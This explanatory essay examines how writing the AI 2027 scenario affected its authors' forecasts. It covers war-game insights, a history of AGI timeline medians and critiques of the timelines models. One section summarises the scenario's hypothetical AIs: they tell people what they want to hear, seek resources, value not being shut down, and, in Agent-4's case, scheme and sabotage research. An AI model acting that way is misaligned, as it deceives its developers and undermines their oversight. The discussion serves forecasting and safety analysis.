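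Alexander names an outside source for the idea here, so the scenario at most strengthened it. The scenario also favours that conclusion because it has only one leading company. Lifland told Filan that a close race would probably leave a smaller gap between the AIs that companies use internally and the ones the public can see, and would create more centres of power able to check each other, though he thought it might also be more dangerous. If the story had included several close rivals, Alexander might have formed a different impression of who would matter.

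#### Where he stayed sceptical

The seventh item on the list is the possibility that superintelligent AIs automate the physical economy very quickly. The historical example is Willow Run, a bomber factory that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the government asked for it, the factory was producing a bomber every hour. It had nearly unlimited money, government support, talented managers and an existing company to build on. Alexander expects superintelligences to have all of these, since investors would be eager and governments would fear falling behind China. He notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. AI 2027 supposes that superintelligences could do in one year what took wartime officials three.

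He wrote that he was sceptical of this, although he could only object "based on vague heuristics". His launch post for Astral Codex Ten also says that he and some other team members expect slower automation than the story describes. That makes it a strange item for a list of updates. He may have moved from thinking that very fast automation was absurd to thinking it was possible but unlikely, though he doesn't say so.

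His doubts count against the worry that describing a future vividly was enough to make him believe the items on his list. His job was to make the whole story engaging, so if vividness were enough, this part should have convinced him. He also deferred to Kokotajlo and the other forecasters, saying that they had done their homework. His colleagues may therefore have influenced him more than the writing did, though even they didn't fully persuade him.

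The eighth item, special economic zones, follows from the software-only singularity. A government has superintelligences in data centres, but the economy outside is still ordinary and rules make it slow to build anything. The natural solution is to give the AIs some land, perhaps in a desert, where the usual rules don't apply. At first they would still need existing car factories and human workers, so Alexander imagines small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit. The idea seems to solve a problem in the plot, so it is easy to see why someone who never had to get the AIs out of their data centres wouldn't think of it.

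Superpersuasion, the ninth item, came up in the team's debates, and they ended up weakly predicting that AIs could become more persuasive than any human. Alexander argues that charisma seems to follow a bell curve, like running speed. The most charismatic person alive is just the most extreme example in a population of a certain size, so it would be a strange coincidence if that person had also reached the physical limit. He adds that the scenario wouldn't change much if superpersuasion were impossible.

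The last item consists mostly of questions, such as which technologies superintelligence will invent first. Lie detectors, superhuman forecasting, ways for AIs to make binding agreements, and drugs or implants that make people smarter would each push society in a different direction. Alexander doesn't forecast their order, and says this is partly why the scenario is vague about life after the singularity.

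### What came out of the games

Sun asked Kokotajlo for an insight he had gained from writing and discussing AI 2027. He began with an example from another scenario, which he wrote at OpenAI and never published. If one company has started an intelligence explosion and its rivals are a few months behind, the rivals have a reason to call for safety rules and transparency, because a slowdown would help them catch up. He told jasmi.news that he wouldn't have thought of this without working through the story. The logic is easy to check because it depends only on what each company wants, but outsiders can't read the scenario to see how it led him there.

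Kokotajlo's example from AI 2027 was lie detectors, which he called perhaps his favourite example of something the team hadn't been thinking about. The idea came up in a war game. The players had AIs that were somewhat better than human researchers and thought fifty times faster, and someone suggested using them to build a polygraph that worked. Leaders who wanted a treaty had not known how to tell whether the other side was cheating. With the polygraph, the two countries could question each other's cabinets every day, and either side could cheat only by keeping it secret from its own chain of command. That made a treaty much more believable. But the president also started using the polygraph to test people for loyalty. Many of them failed, and the game went on to a coup and a counter-coup.

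Alexander's list includes the same invention and a way around it. Officials could lie to their president about the real plan and then send the president to take the test.

Kokotajlo treats games as part of the writing method, which is fair, since the team alternated between writing and playing. But a game adds other people, who want different things and suggest moves the author wouldn't have made. Someone writing alone and asking only what was most likely to happen next might never have thought of lie detectors, so this example is better evidence for playing through a scenario with other people than for writing one alone.

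### Having to name the AI's goals

The authors also had to choose goals for their AIs, because in a story about an AI that works against its company, the AI's actions won't make sense unless it has a goal.

Lifland told Filan that the team asked what goals the AI had and realised they didn't know. They wrote out a set of hypotheses, which grew into a separate research supplement on AI goals, and put the one they thought most likely into the story. In that hypothesis, the AI comes to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge, influence and not being shut down, for their own sake. As he remembered it, they gave it a probability of only perhaps 10% or 20%.

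They then had to explain how the AI would get there. The scenario text on the AI Futures Project site goes through it one model at a time:

- Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it sometimes tells people what they want to hear.
- Agent-3 is honest only about things its training can check. Training on long, difficult tasks teaches it to gather resources and impress people. At first it does these things in order to be a helpful assistant, but working through that reason each time costs effort, and eventually the habits remain without the reason.
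- Agent-4 understands that it wants something different from what the company wants, and schemes to get it.

Lifland said the authors worked out the AI's goals at a whiteboard, asking at each point in the story what the goals were and why. They thought there was no good account of how an AI's goals form, and wanted theirs to be the best. The exercise also brought out a disagreement about what a good outcome would be. Kokotajlo thought an aligned AI would follow the company's written specification for its behaviour. Lifland thought it would more likely have the goals its developers intended, which may differ from what they wrote down. The supplement ended up with several categories of aligned AI.

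Writing AI 2027 doesn't seem to have changed how likely the team thought misalignment was, even though the whole plot depends on it. When Filan asked how they had decided that the AI would be misaligned at all, Lifland said that this was probably the team's median view when they started, and that it is hard to change your view. He said they had tried to stay open to persuasion, but he was still generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. The writing did give them a list of possibilities and a more detailed account of one of them.

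Another part of the plot also reflected a view Kokotajlo already held. Agent-4 stays at its company because the company has most of the computers, whereas rogue AIs in many earlier stories try to escape. It sabotages the research so that the next AI will serve Agent-4's goals. Lifland said that Kokotajlo had been arguing for this idea for a while.

### The ending they could not write

In the more hopeful of the two published endings, the leading company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and succeeds. But it doesn't have time to check properly that the new methods work, because China is close behind. Lifland told Filan that all the authors would agree that the people in this ending couldn't be very confident that things would go well.

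For a while the team tried to write a better ending, one that would still turn out well if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. Lifland said they "had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic". A long delay required geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to make. He considered the attempt a valuable exercise and said the result was useful to know.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about superintelligence, has also doubted the published slowdown ending. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* describes the ending as containing "wildly optimistic miracles" and as an exercise in hope. That agrees with Lifland, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because Larsen used to do research at MIRI.

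It isn't clear how much the failure should change anyone's mind. In 2021, Kokotajlo couldn't write the chapter about 2027 either. He concluded that he was confused, not that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, and a few years later he wrote it with a team. If being unable to write a scenario showed that it wouldn't happen, the race ending should have looked doubtful too.

Still, he failed for a different reason in 2021, when he didn't know what would happen next. For the hopeful ending, the authors seem to have known that they needed a long slowdown that both the United States and China would accept, but they couldn't find a believable way for the two countries to agree to it. Repeatedly failing to make a necessary step believable is at least some evidence about the world, while not knowing what comes next is mainly evidence about the author.

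The more likely the team was to find a realistic good ending if one existed, the more their failure to write one suggests that none exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they started out thinking there was a 40% chance that one existed. If it did, they would find it 70% of the time. If it didn't, they would wrongly believe they had written one 20% of the time. Failing should then lower the 40% to 20%. But if good endings are very hard to write, those rates might be 30% and 10%, and the same failure should lower the 40% only to 34%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and Lifland didn't say that he had changed a probability.

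The method may also be biased against good endings of this kind. If there were a hundred quite different ways to get a long, safe slowdown, only one of which could happen, and each had a 0.3% chance, the total would be 30%. But a writer who tried any one of them would find it far-fetched. Some might start with a shock, such as an AI disaster that frightens both governments into a deal, and Lifland already thought the team had put too few strange events into the story.

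The team also gave itself a difficult starting point. According to the AI Futures Project, both endings begin from the same point in autumn 2027. China is then two months behind, the leading AI is already scheming, and the story's officials think that sabotaging the Chinese project or negotiating a last-minute treaty would be extreme and unlikely to work. At most, the failure is evidence that a robustly good ending is hard to reach from that starting point. It is much weaker evidence that one would be hard to reach if governments started talking in 2025.

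The team's later plans fit this reading. A few months after publication, Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that they were working on two more branches that would split from the story earlier than the existing ones, and that one would illustrate the team's policy recommendations. He didn't say whether the failed ending was the reason. Lifland later described to Filan the separate scenario that became *AI 2040: Plan A*. He said writing it forced them to work out what rules an international agreement would need and what each side would try to do.

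Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the approach would stretch AI development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year, under a deal between the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. The team did eventually write a good outcome with plenty of time in it, by starting earlier and by writing a proposal in which they could choose what the governments did.

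## The dated forecasts: Kokotajlo and Lifland from 2018 to 2026

The authors' accounts of what AI 2027 taught them contain few numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) is the best source for those. It lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI over time, with reasons for many of the changes. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it also calls top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI.

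Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead published the history in January 2026 to correct newspaper articles about a supposed delay in Kokotajlo's forecast. Several of the articles had compared 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with a median-based date from a newer model. Some had also mistaken the model's default output, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

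### Kokotajlo's medians

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Stated reason, or basis of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | about 2070 | A guess from his 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | A guess from his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Concerns the "point of no return", not AGI; no reason |
| August 2021 | 2029 | He recalled this figure in December 2022; no reason |
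| Early 2022 | 2029 | No change; also a later recollection |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Mostly public information about AI |
| November 2023 | 2027 | No change; concerns automating 99% of remote jobs |
| January 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | The "benchmarks and gaps" argument, and a slowdown in pretraining |
| April 2025 | 2028 | No change; concerns the "intelligence explosion" |
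| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | Events were moving more slowly than in AI 2027 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | No reason in the history |

### Lifland's medians

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Stated reason, or basis of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2060 | Concerns "transformative AI"; a later recollection |
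| July 2022 | 2050 | AI did much better than he had forecast on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets; probably GPT-4 and a change in Ajeya Cotra's forecast |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets; partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model, and AI scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The two finished timelines models |
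| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | No real change; the new model's output with his own adjustments |

The early entries are the weakest. Kokotajlo's figures for 2018 and early 2020 come from a single probability he entered on Metaculus, a forecasting website, from which Lifland had to guess a median. The drop from 2050 to 2030 in the first table is also between forecasts of two different events. The earlier forecast was for human-level AI, and the later one was for the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how the arrival of AI turns out. Someone might expect that point to come well before AGI, for example if they thought governments would soon lose the ability to control AI companies. Kokotajlo's view clearly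 changed a lot in 2020, but perhaps not by twenty years.

Lifland's 2060 forecast has a similar problem. It refers to transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He had roughly adopted the estimate of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He distrusted shorter timelines because he thought people who expected AGI soon were more likely to take up AI safety.

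Small changes on the project's graph may not be meaningful. When a forecaster named only a year, the project plotted the forecast at the middle of that year. Lifland's forecast therefore appears about six months earlier in January 2026 than in November 2025, although he had only changed it from "2035" to "January 2035".

### What the stated reasons have in common

Kokotajlo's median moved eight times in this record and Lifland's seven. The next table counts how often each kind of cause appears among the stated reasons. One change can have two causes, so the counts add up to more than the number of changes.

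| | Changes | Writing the story | Models the team built | Other people | News about AI | No reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Lifland | 7 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Neither man credits any change in his median to writing a scenario. Lifland most often cites the timelines models and new AI results as reasons. Kokotajlo gives fewer reasons, but he cites AI news for three of the four changes he explains.

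Some of the classification is debatable. Lifland and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic had developed the argument that moved Kokotajlo in February 2025, so that change could be attributed to colleagues rather than to a model. Nobody asked Kokotajlo or Lifland at the time to list every cause, and Lifland admits he has forgotten two of his. A small effect of the writing could easily have gone unrecorded, but a large one would probably have appeared somewhere in the fifteen changes, particularly since both men recommend writing scenarios and so had reason to mention it.

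### Around the 2021 story

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" between June and August 2021. His last recorded median before then was 2030, from November 2020, and the next two were both 2029. His median therefore moved by at most a year, and even that change may come from the switch between forecasting the point of no return and forecasting AGI.

Kokotajlo gave the 2029 figure for August 2021 in a review sixteen months after he published the story, where he also said his timelines had shortened. By then his median was 2027. People often remember their old views as closer to their current ones than they were. If he did, his actual figure for August 2021 was later than 2029, which would leave even less room for the writing to have shortened his timeline.

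Kokotajlo's biggest changes came when he wasn't writing a dated story. His median had fallen from around 2070 to about 2030 before the vignettes workshop. The next drop, to 2027, came after he joined OpenAI. The history puts that move in early 2022 in one entry and late 2022 in another, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came before he had access to the company's internal information.

### While the team wrote AI 2027

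Between January 2024, when the team started the first draft, and April 2025, when it published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI shifted later by one year and Lifland's shifted earlier by seven, though both worked on the same story. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that imagining a future in detail simply makes it seem more likely, since Kokotajlo spent the period imagining AGI in 2027 and ended it thinking AGI by 2027 was less likely than he had at the start.

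Lifland's median moved seven years earlier, from 2038 to 2035 by the middle of 2024, then to 2032 by December and 2031 by the following April. He attributes the last two changes, four years in all, to the timelines models and to AI scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. He also told Filan that his median moved earlier after he did the modelling.

The first three years are harder to explain because Lifland doesn't remember why he changed his mind. He did so in the months when he was writing the first draft, mostly by himself, and he thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. If writing the story moved either man's median, it most likely happened then. But Lifland has never claimed that it did, and the 2038 figure is an awkward starting point because he gave it in a survey at a scenario workshop. It's unclear from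 the history whether he answered before or after the writing exercise.

In January 2025 Kokotajlo still gave 2027, but in February he wrote that his median was now 2028, mainly because the argument from a colleague's benchmarks and gaps model had convinced him. He added that he was probably convinced because his "intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text, and by early 2025 many researchers thought that scaling it up was producing smaller gains than before.

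METR's graph of time horizons came out in March 2025, so it can't have caused the February change. Kokotajlo later recalled feeling slightly relieved when he saw it, presumably because it suggested slower progress than he had feared. He said most of his move to 2028 had other causes.

### How the two timelines models worked

Both models forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of an AI company better and faster than the company's best engineers. The team chose to forecast this milestone first because a company with such an AI could speed up its own research.

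The time-horizon model extended METR's trend. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The forecaster starts from the longest current horizon, then guesses what horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder and how long each doubling will take. Lifland also adjusted for AI speeding up AI research and for companies having better models internally than the public can use. He ran the calculation many times with values drawn from his ranges, which gave a spread of dates with a median.

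The answer depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon is now one hour and the next doubling will take four months:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 hours (about six months of work) | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
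| 32,768 hours (about sixteen years of work) | 15 | 60 months | 32 months |

When each doubling takes a constant fraction less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after a finite time. In this example, all the doublings together take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. A forecaster who accepts the last column hardly needs to know what horizon a superhuman coder requires, because making that horizon 32 times longer adds only six months.

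Lifland gave 45% weight to steady doublings, 45% to doublings that speed up, and 10% to doublings that slow down. He told Filan that speeding up seemed right to him in principle, because an AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which a trend that doubles at a constant rate never reaches. He also thought that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills, whereas an AI able to do a hundred-year task would need few to do a five-hundred-year one. But he saw little support for speeding up in the data and knew that many people disagreed, so he gave steady doublings equal weight.

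For the benchmarks and gaps model, Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when an AI would match top human performance on RE-Bench. They then listed what would still separate that AI from a superhuman coder. It might have to handle longer tasks and more complicated codebases, work without a test of whether it is succeeding, and do all this cheaply and quickly enough to replace people. They estimated how long AI developers would take to close each gap, then shortened the total to allow for AI helping with the research.

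To take an example with invented numbers, an AI might match top humans on RE-Bench in mid-2026, and closing the remaining gaps might take another 30 months at the current pace. If AI sped up the research by an average of one and a half times, closing the gaps would take 20 months instead, and the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028.

This method makes the forecaster name the steps between an impressive test result and an AI that can do the whole job, and there may be more of them than expected. For Kokotajlo, the list of steps in the model seems to have mattered, rather than the sequence of events in the scenario.

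### Why the same models moved them in opposite directions

The two models put the median for a superhuman coder at 2027 and 2028, much sooner than Lifland expected. His December 2024 median for AGI was 2032, and he allowed about a year between a superhuman coder and AGI, so he presumably expected the coder around 2031. He settled on 2030 for the coder and 2031 for AGI rather than adopting the models' dates, because he thought the framework might rest on a confusion or leave something out, and because other ways of estimating gave later dates.

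Lifland told Filan that when the team began, Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Companies had done little training aimed at such tasks, and Kokotajlo thought that increasing it by a few factors of ten might be enough. He also couldn't think of any benchmark on which AIs would still have room to improve after 2027. The gaps argument bears on that last point because it lists the work that may remain once AIs have reached the top of a benchmark. If the superhuman coder itself might not arrive until 2028, a 2027 median for AGI looked too early.

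The same estimate can move two forecasts in opposite directions. If one person expects an event in 2027 and another in 2037, and each gives a third of the weight to a new estimate of 2031, their forecasts move to about 2028 and 2035. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were eleven years apart in January 2024 and three years apart in April 2025. Sharing a model would produce that convergence, and so would fifteen months of arguing with each other. Writing a scenario would not obviously do so on its own.

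A discussion on LessWrong raised the question of how much the models influenced the scenario. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, compared the timelines model to a rough calculation a blogger might make halfway through a post to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. Kokotajlo asked Lifland to help him reconstruct what had happened, then replied that Habryka's description was somewhat accurate but undersold the models. He said the team had worked on the story and the supporting research in parallel and edited both for months while their views changed. They chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median, which he had reached through arguments about training AIs on long tasks and a crude early version of the gaps model.

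Habryka had also written that if the team disagreed with him, they were probably confused about where their own beliefs came from. That is a reasonable worry about every reason in the two tables, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were trying to remember the order in which they had changed their minds, and they couldn't remember it for takeoff.

### The forecast moved and the story did not

By February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median was later than the date in the story. The team considered setting the whole scenario about a year later but decided against it, because he still thought 2027 was the most likely year and rewriting would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo later said that a new date wouldn't have changed the story's implications, and that they would have rewritten it if the model had convinced them that 2027 was no longer plausible.

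The team disclosed the difference by putting the later median in the scenario's first footnote, and Kokotajlo posted about it on LessWrong. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander went further and suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the authors thought there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster. Kokotajlo said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the gap between the median and the mode.

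Changing a doubling time from four months to five takes seconds in a spreadsheet, but in a story it changes what China knows when it steals a model, who is in office, and how many chips each side has. Authors will therefore tend not to revise a story until their views have changed a lot.

### From December 2025 to August 2026

By July 2025, Lifland had moved his median to 2033 because of corrections prompted by critics and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The team then replaced its April models with the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project announced on 31 December. The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later, mainly because the team assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

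This model replaced the superhuman coder with a lower milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). A company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Forecasts for the two milestones aren't directly comparable, which is another reason to be careful when measuring how far anyone's forecast moved.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
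| January 2026 | AC in late 2029, AGI in December 2030 | AC in early 2032, AGI in January 2035 |
| 2 April 2026 | AC in mid-2028, AGI about 1.5 years sooner than before | AC in mid-2030, AGI about 1.5 years sooner than before |
| 16 August 2026 | Slightly sooner; 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

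The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon tests, and newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he reduced the horizon he thought an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Anthropic's revenue from its coding agent was also growing quickly. These reasons were all developments in AI, which the two men used as inputs to a model.

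In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to forecast the AC. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, their favourite, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

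Kokotajlo's inputs show how hard it is to separate the causes. His uplift of 2 was a judgement based on a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2, an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4, and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. The surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he lengthened it to five, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so the model's forecast partly reflects their opinions. Kokotajlo was struck that the revenue, uplift and time-horizon methods agreed, although the authors acknowledged that they may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views.

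The August update also changed the forecasts, which from then on were conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The authors said they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had already been assuming it.

#### Using the story as a yardstick

The published scenario did affect one of these numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what had happened and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Kokotajlo calculated that the AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

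He described the method as writing down a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it, and then speeding up or slowing down the rest of the forecast to match. To account for this method, he set his AC median one month earlier than the model's output. He also treated the earlier 65% figure as support for his April change.

This is the clearest case of a scenario moving an author's median, and the change was tiny. It came from comparing the scenario with events rather than from writing it. Any reader could have made the same comparison, and a table of dated predictions would have worked as well as a narrative. But the team had such a table only because writing the scenario had made them commit to dozens of specific claims.

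Working together didn't bring Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians closer. A reader commented on the August update that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was less than two and a half years away and that he and Lifland still disagreed as much as ever. Lifland replied that the absolute difference had stayed about the same and called the situation somewhat concerning.

### Takeoff

Nobody has compiled a comparable history of takeoff forecasts. The *Clarifying* post concentrates on timelines because the newspaper articles did, though its authors think takeoff is at least as important. The team has no takeoff median from before it wrote AI 2027, so the effect of the writing on its takeoff forecasts is unknown.

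Kokotajlo and Lifland remember some of the ways models shaped the story's pace. They used a simplified version of a takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson for a "practice scenario" that the team mostly scrapped. Later modelling helped them decide which milestones to feature and how much AI should speed up research at each one. They think an early, crude version of their own takeoff model may have changed the story's pace significantly, but they aren't sure.

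A change in a timeline forecast usually changes the takeoff forecast too, as Lifland explained to Filan. If full coding automation arrives within a year, it must have needed relatively little extra computing power and algorithmic progress, so the steps from there to superintelligence would probably need less of both. Someone who shortens their timeline because of new AI results should therefore usually expect a faster takeoff, even if they have learned nothing about takeoff directly.

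Since publication, the recorded changes in takeoff views have come from models and evidence. In January 2026 Lifland thought the AI Futures Model's takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy. His median for the AC was a year and a half later than the model's and his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier, so his two medians were three years closer together. In April Kokotajlo adjusted his settings, which made takeoff slightly faster.

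In the August update, the team made the model account for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which reduced the predicted chance of a very fast takeoff. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AIs acquire research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, after he saw unpublished work by P-Zero Research. This second change made the predicted takeoff faster.

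Lifland's interview with Filan was probably recorded before the April update, although it came out after AI 2040 in July. Filan gives METR's latest time horizon as 14 hours, which suggests early 2026. So the two-year median Lifland gave in the interview for the time from automated coding to superintelligence most likely belongs with his January forecasts.

### November 2026

On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced a much larger change. All of its authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then employ the best human researchers in the world. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AGI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest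 progress, had a median of the end of 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher, and Lifland's was about 2030.

The biggest cause was a METR report from five days earlier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

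Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. To revise the forecast, the team kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times that month. In these futures, the median arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because the remaining futures had slower growth than most of those selected on November alone. Simple extrapolations that don't use the full model gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

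The forecast has returned roughly to the year in the story, and according to the update's subtitle, the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". Both men had spent most of 2025 moving away from that year, which counts against the suspicion that being famous for a detailed story about 2027 made them quick to accept evidence pointing there. They moved back within a week of the release of a report that they hadn't written.

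The evidence is contested. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the direction of the update was right but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that many people should have updated earlier. AI companies had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he didn't see why people believed it only after hearing it from METR's researchers.

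Ramez Naam raised a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work and that data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AIs completing far shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's measured horizon on its own research tasks, at an 80% success rate, had grown much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR had studied. If he is right, Kokotajlo and Lifland may have to move their medians later again because of new data, the cause of most of their earlier changes.

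## Criticism of AI 2027 and the corrections that followed

The AI 2027 team published their timelines models and code with the story, so critics could test them. Habryka said he would rather people argued against the scenario itself, but the most detailed criticism in 2025 was of the models. The debate was public, and the team later measured how the corrections affected the model's dates. The effect of this criticism is therefore easier to assess than that of most other things that may have influenced the team.

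The longest critique came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He published it in June 2025, after Lifland had checked it for factual errors, and called the models "bad" in the title. He thought some of the estimates were wrong, but his main complaint was that the models were questionably structured and that the authors had barely tested them against data. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in a comment, and the team published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025.

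### A horizon that becomes infinite

titotal concentrated on the time-horizon model, and especially on the accelerating curve to which Lifland gave 45% weight. The team's central estimates started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a first doubling of 4.5 months, with each later doubling 10% shorter than the last. On those figures, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

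The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* gets. The table compares this curve with a steady trend that has the same first doubling. A year of work is about 2,000 hours.

| Horizon reached | Doublings | Months, if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 256 hours (six weeks of work) | 10 | 29 | 45 |
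| 8,192 hours (four years) | 15 | 36 | 68 |
| 262,144 hours (130 years) | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| 268 million hours (134,000 years) | 30 | 43 | 135 |
| Infinite | no limit | 45 | never |

The two columns are almost the same for the first year, so they are hard to tell apart using early data. The figures also leave out the speedup from AIs helping with AI research, which the model adds separately and which makes every date earlier.

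titotal invited his readers to guess what horizon the curve predicts for 2030. The formula returns a negative number with an imaginary part, because 2030 comes after the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. He accepted that a formula can break down eventually and still be a fair approximation for a few years, and the model does stop using it once the AI is good enough to count as a superhuman coder. But he wanted a reason to prefer this curve to others.

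To show how much the choice matters, he fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable numbers and grew faster than exponentially, and they fitted the data almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

### How little the starting point mattered

Peter Johnson had already raised a related problem with Lifland on LessWrong. He reported that the model's answer hardly depended on how long a task AIs can do now, which is strange for a model meant to extend a trend from the present. This happens because the formula above doesn't include the 15 minutes, so the date of the infinite horizon depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10%.

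Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of work. If today's horizon were 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter than it is, reaching ten years would take more than thirteen years longer with a constant doubling time. With shrinking doubling times, it would take only eight months longer, moving from month 37 to month 45. A Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full model, which also includes slower kinds of growth, and the most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026.

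Lifland at first defended the model, pointing out that the median in Johnson's own chart moved from 2027 to 2035 as the starting horizon changed, which is a large difference. Johnson replied that the problem was with the median itself. The model simulates many futures, and in 40–45% of them the horizon becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Those futures alone nearly determine the median.

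Lifland agreed with part of this. He accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short, and said the team had in effect set its assumptions about acceleration to suit the present horizon. The two then talked by phone or video without agreeing on everything, and Lifland added some changes to his list. His May update of the model included two possible improvements he had mentioned, uncertainty about the 10% and a chance that the acceleration starts later instead of at once.

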